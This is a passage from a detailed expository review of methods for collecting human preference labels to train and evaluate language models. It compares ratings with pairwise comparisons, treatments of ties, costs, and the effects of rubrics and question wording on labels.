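The paper's introduction gives the disagreement between the two formats as 58% for humans and 59.4% for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that did the same tasks, but its detailed results swap these figures. Either way, most of the disagreement for humans comes from ties. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

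Ratings produced more ties than comparisons did, 40.8% against 30.9%. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, so raters were using only three scores to separate most of them. With so few scores, a rater can give two answers the same rating but still pick one in a direct comparison because of a small preference. It's fair to count these pairs as disagreements between the two methods if a project needs to know which answer to train on, but that doesn't mean the raters changed their minds.

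The two formats also had different raters, which later writers sometimes miss. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, write that the same people supplied both kinds of label. As a baseline for the effect of changing raters, Bansal and colleagues report that within the comparison format, a fourth rater agreed with the majority of the other three 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side said "equal". Applying that rule to the table above gives 63.1% agreement between formats. Changing both the raters and the format therefore produced about as much disagreement as changing the raters alone.

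This doesn't rule out an effect of format, because pooled labels should be steadier than a single rater's, but the headline figure doesn't measure that effect. In another test, raters saw both answers together and scored each from 1 to 7. Their verdicts disagreed with those from the separate ratings on 58% of pairs, even though the scale was the same. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see the answers together, but ordinary inconsistency between raters could also produce such a figure.

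The raters' explanations give some support to the idea that those who compared answers had different priorities from those who scored them. For one pair, the raters who compared preferred the denser answer and found the other dull, while those who scored marked the denser answer down for not following the instructions. The disagreements also tended to involve answers of similar quality.

### What happened to the models

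Bansal and colleagues also trained two reward models, one to predict ratings and the other on comparisons, excluding ties. They had too few human labels for this, so they used GPT-3.5 to produce 24,600 ratings for $150 (about 0.6 cents each) and 46,500 comparisons for $600 (about 1.3 cents each). GPT-3.5 judged each comparison twice, once with the answers in each order.

For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca generated 64 answers and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. Human raters then judged the chosen answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, again using both formats. In the comparisons, randomly picked Alpaca answers won 33.9% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to this win rate.

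| Format of the human test | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Ratings | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Each reward model beat the other in the test that used its own format. The researchers call this evaluation inconsistency. However, with 553 instructions, sampling error on each win rate could be as much as four percentage points either way, so the 0.7-point difference in the second row could easily be chance, and the 5.9-point difference in the first is only borderline. The experiment does show that a comparison test and a rating test of the same answers can suggest very different gains.

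All these models are now obsolete, and later work only partially supports training on comparisons. Zhao and colleagues trained an image model on its own judgments of paintings and measured how closely its scores matched the experts' order, with 1 as a perfect match. The match was 0.557 after training on its own ratings, 0.628 after training on the majority verdicts of its own comparisons, and 0.709 when the researchers converted comparisons into scores before training. However, the experts' order came mainly from comparisons, which may have favoured models trained on comparisons.

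Results for AI judges, models that evaluate other models' answers, are mixed as well. In *MENLO* (2025), judges predicted preferences up to 18% more accurately when they compared two answers than when they scored each one alone. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) reports no significant difference between the formats, but many judges in that experiment gave every answer the same score, so all their pairs became ties. One model that did vary its scores was better at rating than at comparing for one of the qualities tested. None of these later experiments trained models on human labels from both formats, so they don't show whether people's comparisons make better training data than their ratings.

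### The same raters in both formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev gave the same 33 raters both tasks, which separated the effect of format from differences between people. Each rater scored 80 answers from 1 to 5 and compared the same answers in 40 pairs at another time and in a different order.

Raters agreed with each other about equally well in both formats. Agreement was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for graded comparisons, measured with a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. When the researchers converted ratings into preferences, two raters gave the same verdict on 54% of pairs, compared with 59% for direct comparisons. But raters picked opposite winners less often with ratings, on 14% of pairs instead of 19%. The researchers found no evidence that comparisons were easier or less ambiguous than ratings.

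In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, individual raters reached the same verdict in both formats on 60% of pairs and picked opposite winners on 12%. Part of the 40% mismatch is probably ordinary inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who repeated comparisons in the same format after three days made the same choice only 68% of the time. Dsouza and Kovatchev didn't ask raters to repeat a task in the same format, so they couldn't measure how much of the mismatch the change of format caused.

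Raters also disagreed on different items under each format, and the sets of most disputed items overlapped by only about a quarter. Combining both kinds of label left overall agreement almost the same. A project that uses disagreement between two raters to find "subjective" items may therefore get a different list if it changes the question.

These results conflict with the common belief, repeated in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), that comparisons often bring higher agreement because they simplify the task. Zhao and colleagues, however, did find that experts' rankings of the paintings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons (0.795) than from ratings (0.697), on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The gap tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception. They also report that Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation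 in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgement*, found higher agreement when raters judged translations side by side than when they marked errors in one at a time.

In the paintings experiment, an expert scored each painting once for each quality but compared it with about 24 others, which gave comparisons more chances to show small differences. However, the researchers report that comparisons kept their advantage when they equalised the number of judgments. Differences in experts' strictness can't explain the gap either, because the researchers turned each expert's scores into a ranking first. A more likely cause is that experts had only five possible scores, so many of the 50 paintings in each category tied. Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters only had to separate two answers at a time, so the coarse scale mattered less. Both experiments measured agreement on questions that were at least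 partly matters of taste, so neither shows that one format is more accurate.

### What each format costs

Popp, Keck and colleagues (2025), in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, timed four rating formats at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. Twenty people, five per format, judged eight answers to a question about a company web page, two from each of four language models. Most formats covered ten qualities, such as correctness and fluency, but best-worst scaling covered only honesty and comprehensibility. In the "agreement with criteria" format, raters said whether an answer had each quality, or answered "I don't know". Pay was €12 an hour.

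| Format | Judgments per rater | Average time | Pay per rater | Pay per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring (1 to 5) | 80 | 26 minutes | €5.29 | 6.6 cents |
| Agreement with criteria | 80 | 33 minutes | €6.52 | 8.2 cents |
| Best-worst scaling | 28 sets of four | 38 minutes | €7.65 | 27 cents |
| A/B comparison | 280 | 61 minutes | €12.28 | 4.4 cents |

Popp and colleagues call direct scoring the most cost-effective format and A/B comparison the most expensive. But the A/B raters compared each of eight texts with every other, which meant 28 pairs for each of ten qualities. A/B comparison was the cheapest format per judgment, although raters saw the same texts repeatedly and some resorted to skimming.

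The cheaper format depends on the number of answers per prompt. Comparing every pair of 16 answers takes 120 comparisons, while scoring each answer takes only 16 ratings. With two answers, as in most training data, one comparison replaces two ratings, but this may save little if raters spend most of their time reading. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites a human labelling cost of $0.0022 per token (a word or part of one). At that price, judging two 200-token answers costs 88 cents whether the rater compares them or scores each one.

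Popp and colleagues also estimate that, to tell the eight texts apart reliably, a project would need 13 raters with direct scoring, at a total cost of €69, or 187 with A/B comparison, at €2,297. These estimates are based on data from five people per format and could be far off.

The format also changed some of the results. Raters placed GPT-4 first and Mistral last in every format, but A/B comparison put Luminous-Base ahead of LLaMA, while direct scoring put it behind. To check validity, the researchers compared the raters' rankings with an automated measure of how similar each text was to a reference answer. The rankings from all four formats correlated strongly with this measure. This is a weak test of accuracy because the researchers had used the same measure to choose each model's worst text, so the differences it picked up were unusually large.

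### When more laborious feedback helps

A project could also ask raters to explain what is wrong with an answer. Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues tested this in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models* (2026), using short video clips with one-sentence descriptions, half of which contained errors. The 136 people in the final sample each reviewed up to 100 clips in 30 minutes for course credit. Depending on their group, they said whether each description was correct, marked the wrong words, corrected the wrong words, or wrote free text.

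Yes-or-no answers were the fastest, followed by marking words. Correcting words and writing free text took longest. The researchers scored feedback by how many parts of the description, such as the action and the object, a participant had handled correctly. Free text scored highest overall, but marking or correcting words was not significantly better than answering yes or no. The scoring favored free text, since participants could earn extra points for adding correct details, while a yes-or-no answer could score only 0 or 1. In the last quarter of the session, free text scored lower than both marking and correcting words.

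The researchers then trained two video models on the feedback. Without any feedback, both models judged descriptions with 40% accuracy.

| Feedback used | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Marked words | 80% | 57% |
| Corrected words | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Marking words took participants longer than answering yes or no, but it produced only marginally better results with LLaVA-NeXT-Video (both figures round to 80%) and worse results with Video-LLaVA. Shahriari and colleagues suggest that people may disagree about which words are wrong even when they agree that the description is wrong. The model results are tentative because the test used only ten clips and the standard prompt included a participant's feedback, which could reveal the answer.

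### Which format suits which item

For short items with a checkable answer, it makes sense to ask raters whether each answer is correct, because a comparison doesn't record when both are wrong. Bansal and colleagues likewise suggest that yes-or-no feedback may suit the steps of a mathematical proof. When both answers are acceptable and the difference is a matter of taste, a comparison can pick up preferences too small to change a score. A graded comparison is useful if the strength of the preference also matters.

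Long factual answers, advanced code and difficult mathematics are hard to judge in any format. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that a rater comparing two such answers may miss a single false statement and judge by writing style instead. Placing the answers side by side helps when they contradict each other, as in the temperature example, but not when they share a mistake. For these tasks, asking raters to judge correctness and style separately is safer than asking for one overall preference.

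Deciding whether a model is good enough to release requires ratings against a fixed standard or comparisons with an answer of known quality. Best-worst scaling works well for placing many short texts on a fine scale. For ordinary training data with two answers per prompt, a reasonable compromise is to ask raters which answer is better and then whether the better one is acceptable. The second question takes little extra reading and identifies cases where the better answer is still bad.

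## What happens when raters may call a tie?

Any project that collects comparisons has to decide whether raters may say that neither answer is better. Raters often call a tie when they are allowed to. About a quarter of the labels in MultiPref are ties. *TODO* (2024), a paper on training with three-way preferences, reports 29.4% ties in a set of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a prompt to two unnamed models and vote on the answers. If raters have to choose, every such pair gets a winner, but some of those choices are guesses.

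### Four meanings of a tie

A tie can mean that two answers are equally good or equally bad, but it can also reflect the rater's uncertainty or haste, and the label is the same in every case. Suppose the question is when climbers first reached the summit of Everest, which was in 1953. If both answers are 1953, a rater may call a tie because they are equally good. If both are 1963, the rater may call a tie because they are equally bad. If one is 1953 and the other is 1954, a tie probably means that the rater can't tell which is right. A rater in a hurry may also call a tie without looking at either answer.

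Some projects have separate options for ties between good items and ties between bad ones. Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, cite one in which people could call two documents equally relevant or equally non-relevant to a search, but had no option for "can't tell".

When researchers infer a tie from equal ratings, the rater may still be able to tell the answers apart. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), an AI judge could score answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. It gave equal scores to both answers in 3,662 pairs where one was known to be better. When it compared those answers directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy.

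### Arguments for and against a tie option

Raters often have a slight preference that they wouldn't bother to report if they could call a tie. Forced choice records these preferences, and a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons can learn from them even if they favour the better answer only 60% of the time. Forced choice also stops raters who are paid per item from clicking "tie" without reading, which a project manager would find hard to challenge because a tie is plausible for most pairs.

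But inattentive raters who are forced to choose can still click on an answer without reading, and the resulting label looks like a careful one. Raters must also choose when two answers are equally good. If they choose at random, their choices roughly cancel out over many comparisons. If they share a habit, such as picking the longer answer, forced choice records their indifference as a consistent preference for length, and the reward model learns it.

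More than 150 years ago, Gustav Fechner, a founder of the experimental study of perception, let people give undecided answers and divided those answers equally between the two options. According to *Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods* (Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues, 2023), later theorists discredited the practice, but some researchers have since returned to it. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) calls the tie option "a controversial issue".

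### The Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas

Statisticians have extended the Bradley-Terry formula to allow ties in two main ways. Both start from its older form, which gives each answer a strength λ, and add a parameter ν that controls how common ties are.

Rao and Kupper published theirs in 1967:

P(A wins) = λA / (λA + νλB)

P(B wins) = λB / (λB + νλA)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)λAλB / ((λA + νλB)(λB + νλA))

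As Chen and colleagues explain, Rao and Kupper reasoned that people can't perceive very small differences. A rater forms a noisy impression of the gap between the two scores and calls a tie if that impression is smaller than a threshold. The threshold equals the natural logarithm of ν, so when ν is 1, the threshold is zero and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Suppose A has a strength of 2, B has a strength of 1, and ν is 1.5. A wins with probability 2 / (2 + 1.5), or 57%. B wins with probability 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%. The remaining 18% are ties, which matches the third formula: 1.25 × 2 / (3.5 × 4) = 0.18. Two answers of equal strength would tie 20% of the time.

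Davidson's version dates from 1970. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, write it as follows:

P(A wins) = λA / (λA + λB + ν√(λAλB))

P(B wins) = λB / (λA + λB + ν√(λAλB))

P(tie) = ν√(λAλB) / (λA + λB + ν√(λAλB))

Davidson wanted the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to equal the ratio of their strengths, however many ties there were. With strengths of 2 and 1, A should win twice as often as B. The Rao-Kupper formula doesn't keep this ratio, since A wins 57% of the time and B 25%, or about 2.3 times as often. In Davidson's formula, ν can be any number from 0 upwards, and 0 gives Bradley-Terry. In the example, setting ν to 0.46 produces the same 18% of ties, with A winning 55% of the time and B 27%.

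### Dropping ties or splitting them

Many projects avoid these formulas by discarding ties or by counting each tie as half a win for each side, as Chatbot Arena has done. Assigning each tie to a random side gives the same result as half-wins on average, but with more noise. The table shows the gap between A's and B's scores that a Bradley-Terry model would then estimate in the example. The true gap is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69.

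| Treatment of ties | If raters follow Rao-Kupper | If raters follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Split equally | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Dropping ties doesn't bias the estimated gap between two outputs if Davidson's formula describes the raters, but it exaggerates the gap if Rao and Kupper's does. Splitting ties, by counting each as half a vote for each output, shrinks the gap under either formula. In simulations, *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* likewise found that splitting ties biased the estimated differences downwards, though it made the estimates more precise.

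The choice between dropping ties and splitting them evenly matters more when ties are common. If raters call a tie on 90 of 100 comparisons, prefer A on eight and prefer B on two, dropping the ties gives A a win rate of 80%. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives A 53%.

In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) calculate that, if the Rao-Kupper formula is correct, splitting ties at random makes the estimated gap too small by up to ln((1 + ν²) / 2ν). This limit is 0.08 when ν is 1.5 and 0.96 when ν is 5. When ν is 5, two-thirds of equally good pairs tie, and a gap of 0.69 would be estimated as 0.39.

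Liu and colleagues use this result to argue that forced choice distorts reward models. They assume that raters who would have called a tie pick a side at random, but Rao and Kupper's reasoning doesn't require that. A rater whose impression falls below the threshold may still lean slightly towards A. If raters always followed such leanings when forced to choose, A would win 67% of the time in the example, which is the Bradley-Terry probability, and the estimated gap would be correct. The harm from forced choice therefore depends on how much raters know about the pairs they would have called ties.

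### The same items with and without a tie option

No published experiment appears to have had raters judge the same AI answers with and without a tie option. The closest is Hui and Berberich's work on search results. Crowdworkers on CrowdFlower saw a query and two web pages and said which page was more relevant. In one version they had to choose, and in the other they could call the pages equivalent. The researchers combined at least three labels per pair and compared the results with relevance grades from trained judges. The judges had used up to six grades, which the researchers reduced to three by leaving out pages with two of the grades and merging two others.

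On the 576 pairs whose pages still had different grades, forced choices were right 81% of the time. With the tie option, the crowd picked the right page on 62% of pairs, picked the wrong one on 7% and called a tie on 31%, so its accuracy depends on how ties are counted.

| Scoring of ties on pairs with a known winner | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A tie is wrong | 62% |
| A tie is half right | 77% |
| Ties are left out | 90% |

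Hui and Berberich conclude that the tie option significantly lowered quality. Most of the difference on these pairs comes from counting ties as errors. If each tie counts as half correct, forced choice is ahead by only four percentage points. The 90% figure doesn't show that the option made people more accurate, because the pairs they called ties were probably the hardest. If forcing a choice changed only the ties, the crowd was right on about 62% of them, so it had some useful information about those pairs.

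The crowd's ties were not a good guide to which pages were equivalent. It called a tie on about 310 of the 792 pairs, but the pages had different grades in 58% of these. Workers also agreed with each other less when they could call a tie, with a kappa of 0.25 instead of 0.50. When the researchers looked only at whether workers had called a tie, not which page they preferred, kappa fell to 0.07. Workers apparently disagreed widely about how large a difference had to be to matter. This may also explain why Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters agreed much more often when "no preference" was treated as compatible with any choice.

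Ties also weren't reliably transitive, so a project that finds A tied with B and B tied with C can't assume that A ties with C. When the crowd tied at least two of the three pairs among three pages, it tied all three only 32% of the time. A threshold can produce this pattern, because two differences too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one.

Raters showed little sign of using ties to save time. They took an average of 34 seconds per pair when they had to choose and 32 seconds when they could call a tie, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, the platform removed raters who failed too many test questions, so this may not hold for a project without such checks.

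Jenadeleh and colleagues tested crowdworkers on a task with an unambiguous answer. The workers saw two images for five seconds, one with 300 dots and one with 302 to 340, and said which had more. The 235 people in the analysis each did 40 of these comparisons with a "not sure" button and 40 without it. The totals for their labels are as follows.

| Label | Forced choice | With "not sure" |
|---|---|---|
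| Right | 71.7% | 65.3% |
| Wrong | 28.3% | 24.7% |
| Not sure | n/a | 10.0% |

Splitting the "not sure" labels equally gives 70.3%, slightly below forced choice. If people's other labels stayed the same when they were forced to choose, they were right on about 65% of the pairs they would have marked "not sure". This is close to the estimate for web pages, and in both cases people did better than the random guessing that Liu and colleagues assumed.

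The button didn't remove many guesses. On the hardest pairs, which compared 300 dots with 302, people used it only 14% of the time. When they did choose an image, they were right 52.5% of the time, hardly better than chance. The button reduced the median rating of mental demand from 77.5 to 75 out of 100, but the median for overall workload was 57.5 in both versions. Jenadeleh and colleagues report that a standard statistical curve fitted the data better when the option was available.

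The two experiments suggest that making raters choose can recover a little information from close pairs, and that raters offered a tie will still guess on many of those pairs. However, judging AI answers takes longer and involves more than counting dots or choosing a web page.

### What draws on Chatbot Arena show

Chatbot Arena ranks models from users' votes. Under a rating system such as Elo, a tie brings the two models' ratings closer together. A model rated 200 points above its opponent is expected under Elo to win 76% of the time, so a tie lowers its rating. If the system moves ratings by at most 10 points per vote, the model loses 2.6 points.

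Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, questioned whether draws show that models are equally good. They used three datasets from the site with about 160,000 votes, 30% to 40% of them draws. They went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They did this for four rating systems, with and without updates after draws.

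Leaving out those updates improved prediction accuracy by a relative 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system, even though the systems still had to predict draws. For Elo on one dataset, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Leaving out the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come merely from using fewer votes.

To see what affects the chance of a draw, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rate 3,000 queries for difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones. If 35% of votes on other queries were draws, a ratio of 1.37 would mean 48% for the easiest queries. These results make sense if both models get easy factual questions right. The closeness of the two models' ratings was almost useless for predicting draws.

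*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), by contrast, reports that among pairs of Chatbot Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% when the models were closely matched. These rates are much lower than those in Tang and colleagues' data, so the two analyses may cover different votes or count ties differently. Work by Ameli and colleagues could partly reconcile the two findings. In 1.37 million votes, 20.4% of which were ties, they found that the Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas predicted ties poorly with a single value of ν. Letting ν vary between pairs of models greatly reduced the errors, which suggests that tie rates depend on closeness but also on other factors.

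Tang and colleagues' result is a reason to be careful with ties when ranking models, but not to remove them from training data. If two models give the right date for the first ascent of Everest, a tie is little evidence about which model is better overall. It is still the correct label for those two answers, and a reward model should score them about equally.

### Training on ties

Developers have often discarded ties. Chen and colleagues note that the team behind Meta's 2024 model Llama 3 removed pairs of similar answers before direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on comparisons by making chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model.

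To test whether ties could be useful, Chen and colleagues trained models to translate and summarise. For each sentence in the main translation test, they generated 32 translations and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner, made the results worse. This decline disappeared when the researchers labelled the pairs as ties and replaced DPO's Bradley-Terry formula with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson formula. With either replacement, training on a tie pulls the model's scores for the two translations together instead of pushing them apart as a win does.

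The resulting models did about as well as those trained only on clear pairs, but they differed less from the starting model. They were also better at recognising ties. The Rao-Kupper version correctly classified 72% of new ties and 75% of new clear pairs, compared with 33% and 87% for ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs.

Liu and colleagues used language models to find ties in HH-RLHF. A version of Llama 3 found 847 among more than 160,000 pairs, while Alibaba's Qwen2 found 3,553. Training with the Rao-Kupper formula generally beat ordinary DPO once ties made up a large enough share of the data, although AI judges decided the winners. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ties labelled by people, and Chen and colleagues' ties didn't come from raters either. Both experiments therefore show what a model can learn from answers of similar measured quality, but people may also call a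 tie because they can't tell which answer is better or did not look.

A simpler method treats a tie as a label halfway between a win and a loss, so the training penalty is smallest when the reward model gives both answers the same score. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) reports that including some tied pairs this way worked better than including none. It argues that a separate parameter for ties is unnecessary because a reward model needs to capture the general direction of people's preferences, not predict how often they will call a tie.

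### When to trust a tie

A tie is most informative when the rater has read both answers and could have noticed a difference, as with two short, correct answers to a factual question or two jokes that the rater finds equally funny. A tie between two long programs that the rater can't run probably means the rater can't tell which is better. Training a reward model to score those programs equally would be a mistake, since one of them may not work. It would be better to send the pair to someone who can check.

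Projects can mix in pairs with an obvious winner to check for raters who call ties without reading. Jenadeleh and colleagues did something similar by occasionally having raters compare 300 dots with about 450. A rater who calls ties on such pairs is probably not paying attention. A high tie rate on ordinary items is weaker evidence of inattention, because careful raters also differ in how large a difference they think is worth reporting.

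Follow-up questions would make the remaining ties more useful. After calling a tie, raters could say whether both answers are good, both are bad or they can't tell, and then which one they would pick if they had to. Liu and colleagues describe a similar second step, in which raters choose a winner for each tie, but only as a theoretical exercise. Asking real raters to choose would record weak preferences separately from strong ones and show directly whether the weak ones are better than guesses.

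## Do rubrics and the wording of the question change the labels?

A project can let raters decide for themselves what makes one answer better than another, give them a rubric (a written list of criteria), or build the criteria into its questions. This choice can change how often raters use a label by several percentage points. It is harder to tell whether the choice makes labels more accurate, because many experiments measure only agreement, and some test AI judges instead of people.

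### Holistic and analytic rubrics

Raters using a holistic rubric weigh all the criteria and give one overall score. With an analytic rubric, they score each criterion separately, and a formula combines the scores. The choice of formula can change which answer ranks first, even if the raters agree on every score.

The election example from Bai and colleagues' test set illustrates this. It has an honest but unhelpful answer and a fluent but misleading one. Suppose every rater scores the honest answer 5 out of 5 for truthfulness, 1 for completeness and 5 for clarity, and the misleading answer 2, 5 and 5.

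| Combining rule | Honest answer | Misleading answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three scores | 3.67 | 4.00 | Misleading |
| Weighted average, with truthfulness counting for half | 4.00 | 3.50 | Honest |
| Lowest score | 1 | 2 | Misleading |
| Number of scores of 4 or more | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Pareto dominance | n/a | n/a | No winner |

Only the weighted average produces the gold label, which is the honest answer.

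Under Pareto dominance, an answer wins only if it scores at least as well as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. This avoids choosing weights, but it leaves many pairs undecided. If each answer were equally likely to be ahead on each of four criteria, independently and with no ties, one would dominate the other in only 12.5% of pairs (2 × 0.5⁴). The share is higher if answers that do well on one criterion tend to do well on the others.

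A holistic rubric needs no formula, but each rater weighs the criteria privately. Two raters may agree that the misleading answer is fluent and wrong but still choose differently, and their labels won't show why. With an analytic rubric, the project team can change the weights later and recalculate the winners without asking the raters again.

### What human raters do with rubrics

People's overall scores and their answers to detailed questions don't always rank texts in the same order. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, measured this with labels from existing datasets. In one dataset, three experts scored 250 language model responses from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether each response met each part of the instruction.

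Huynh and colleagues ranked the answers by overall score and by the share of "yes" answers each received, then compared the two rankings. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was about 0.53. If there were no ties, the two rankings would agree on the order of about 77% of pairs.

Some of the mismatch may come from scoring by the share of "yes" answers, which gives every requirement equal weight. If someone asks for a short, polite letter in Spanish and gets a short, polite letter in English, the letter meets two of the three requirements, but most people would call it a failure.

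For student essays, the match was somewhat closer, with a tau of 0.59 to 0.68 depending on the essay question. However, different people gave the two kinds of score, and the criteria differed. For example, one analytic rubric included writing conventions, which raters using the holistic rubric had to ignore, so raters could follow their instructions perfectly and still disagree. Neither dataset has gold labels for overall quality, so these comparisons don't show which kind of rubric is more accurate.

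There is some evidence that detailed instructions can improve accuracy. Huynh and colleagues cite Wu and Quinn (2017), who found that naming the tools to use and giving concrete examples made people more accurate when they lacked relevant knowledge. This suggests that a rubric could help ordinary raters more than experts, at least where it supplies information they need.

In *ResearchQA*, Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write research questions and rubrics from survey articles in 75 fields, then had 31 raters with PhD-level expertise check a sample. Most rubric items were questions about whether an answer mentioned a particular finding, explained a point or cited a particular paper. The experts thought 87% of the items deserved at least a sentence in an answer. But they expected an omission to make the answer worse for only 69% to 74% of items, depending on how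 the researchers produced the rubric. A rater who took off marks for every missing item would therefore penalise some omissions that experts consider harmless.

The experts also compared pairs of answers and agreed with each other 84% of the time. They scored how well answers covered the rubric too, so it isn't clear how often they would have agreed without one. Neither Yifei and colleagues nor Huynh and colleagues had people judge the same answers with and without a rubric, which would be the most direct test of its effect on accuracy.

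### What rubrics do for AI judges

Researchers have tested rubric changes more directly on AI judges. Huynh and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, two 2024 models, several versions of the same rubrics and compared their scores with the human scores. The table shows Kendall's tau between each model's scores and the experts' scores for the 250 answers to instructions. It compares overall scores with overall scores, and yes-or-no answers with yes-or-no answers.

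| Version of the rubric | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Yes-or-no questions, one at a time | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Yes-or-no questions, all at once | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Splitting the judgment into smaller questions did not bring the models closer to the experts. When the models answered all the questions at once, they were strongly biased towards "yes". Huynh and colleagues link this to confirmation bias, in which an early impression influences later judgments. People who fill in a long checklist might show the same bias, but this experiment varied the procedure only for the models.

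For essays, the researchers also added context and three scored examples to the analytic rubrics, and asked about each criterion separately. On word choice in one set of essays, GPT-4o's tau was 0.44 when it scored all the criteria together, 0.45 when it scored them separately, and 0.55 when it also had the examples and context. Adding the examples and context lowered Llama's tau from 0.55 to 0.51. A rubric change that helps one AI judge may therefore make another worse, and neither result shows how people would respond.

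Yifei and colleagues found that a rubric helped an AI judge slightly. GPT-4.1-mini matched the experts' preferred answer 71% of the time without a rubric and 74% with one. Without the rubric, the model compared the two answers twice, once in each order. With the rubric, each answer earned 4 points for every comparison it won, plus 0 to 4 points for how well it covered each rubric item. With eight items, coverage was worth up to 32 points and the comparisons only 8. An answer that lost both comparisons could therefore still win if its coverage score was more than 8 points higher, an average of just over one point per item.

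The wording of individual items also matters. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) studied a checklist of 21 yes-or-no questions about research papers. On the worst item, AI judges matched human experts about 10% of the time. Random answers would match about half the time, so the models probably interpreted the question differently from the experts.

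The researchers then revised the checklist by replacing vague terms with things a reader could observe, splitting questions that asked two things at once, removing "if so" follow-ups, and limiting the questions to information a paper could be expected to report. Agreement between the models and experts improved, even after correction for chance. However, they compared the models' answers to the new questions with expert labels based on the old ones, so they did not test whether the new wording also helped people.

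Clearer items are a sensible aim for human raters too, but the last of these changes has a drawback. Raters can agree more easily on whether a paper reports its sample size than on whether the sample was large enough. A checklist that keeps only the first question will produce better agreement, but it will measure how fully a paper reports its methods rather than how good they are.

### When a rubric leaves something out

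A rubric can also make raters agree on the wrong answer. Suppose the rubric for the election example covers completeness and clarity but not truthfulness. The honest answer then scores 1 for completeness and 5 for clarity, and the misleading one scores 5 for both. The misleading answer wins on average score, lowest score and number of high scores. It also wins under Pareto dominance, which gave no winner when the rubric included truthfulness. Every rater could apply this rubric carefully, and every label would still be wrong. Changing the combining rule can't fix this, because none of the scores measure truthfulness.

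The ResearchQA rubrics have a milder form of the problem, because they give credit for covering particular points and longer answers tend to cover more. When Yifei and colleagues removed a 250-word limit, the average answer from Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research grew from 267 words to 1,431, and its coverage rose from 76% to 85%. The extra text may have been useful, but coverage doesn't measure whether it was worth reading or entirely true. An AI judge did this scoring, but a person who scored only coverage would miss the same things.

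Project teams can look for missing criteria by asking raters which answer they prefer overall before they see the rubric. If raters often prefer the answer that scores lower on the rubric, they may be noticing something the rubric omits. They may also be responding to charm or length, so someone has to read the conflicting cases before adding a criterion.

### Five versions of the same two questions

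The arrangement of questions can affect labels even when every rater has the same definitions. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific to judge whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the task and, in each version, collected three labels for each of 3,000 tweets.

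| Version of the task | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one page | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Separate pages for each tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Separate pages for each tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

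Raters used both labels least often when the questions shared a page. Kern and colleagues suggest that some raters may have ticked one box and moved on, or that seeing the categories together may have made raters focus too much on how they differ. The hate speech option also came first on the page, and they say they should have tested the reverse order.

Question order affected the labels in some of the other versions. When raters answered one question for all their tweets before answering the other, they labelled 59.0% of the tweets offensive if the question about offensiveness came first and 54.4% if it came second. Boredom may explain the difference, but the researchers did not test this.

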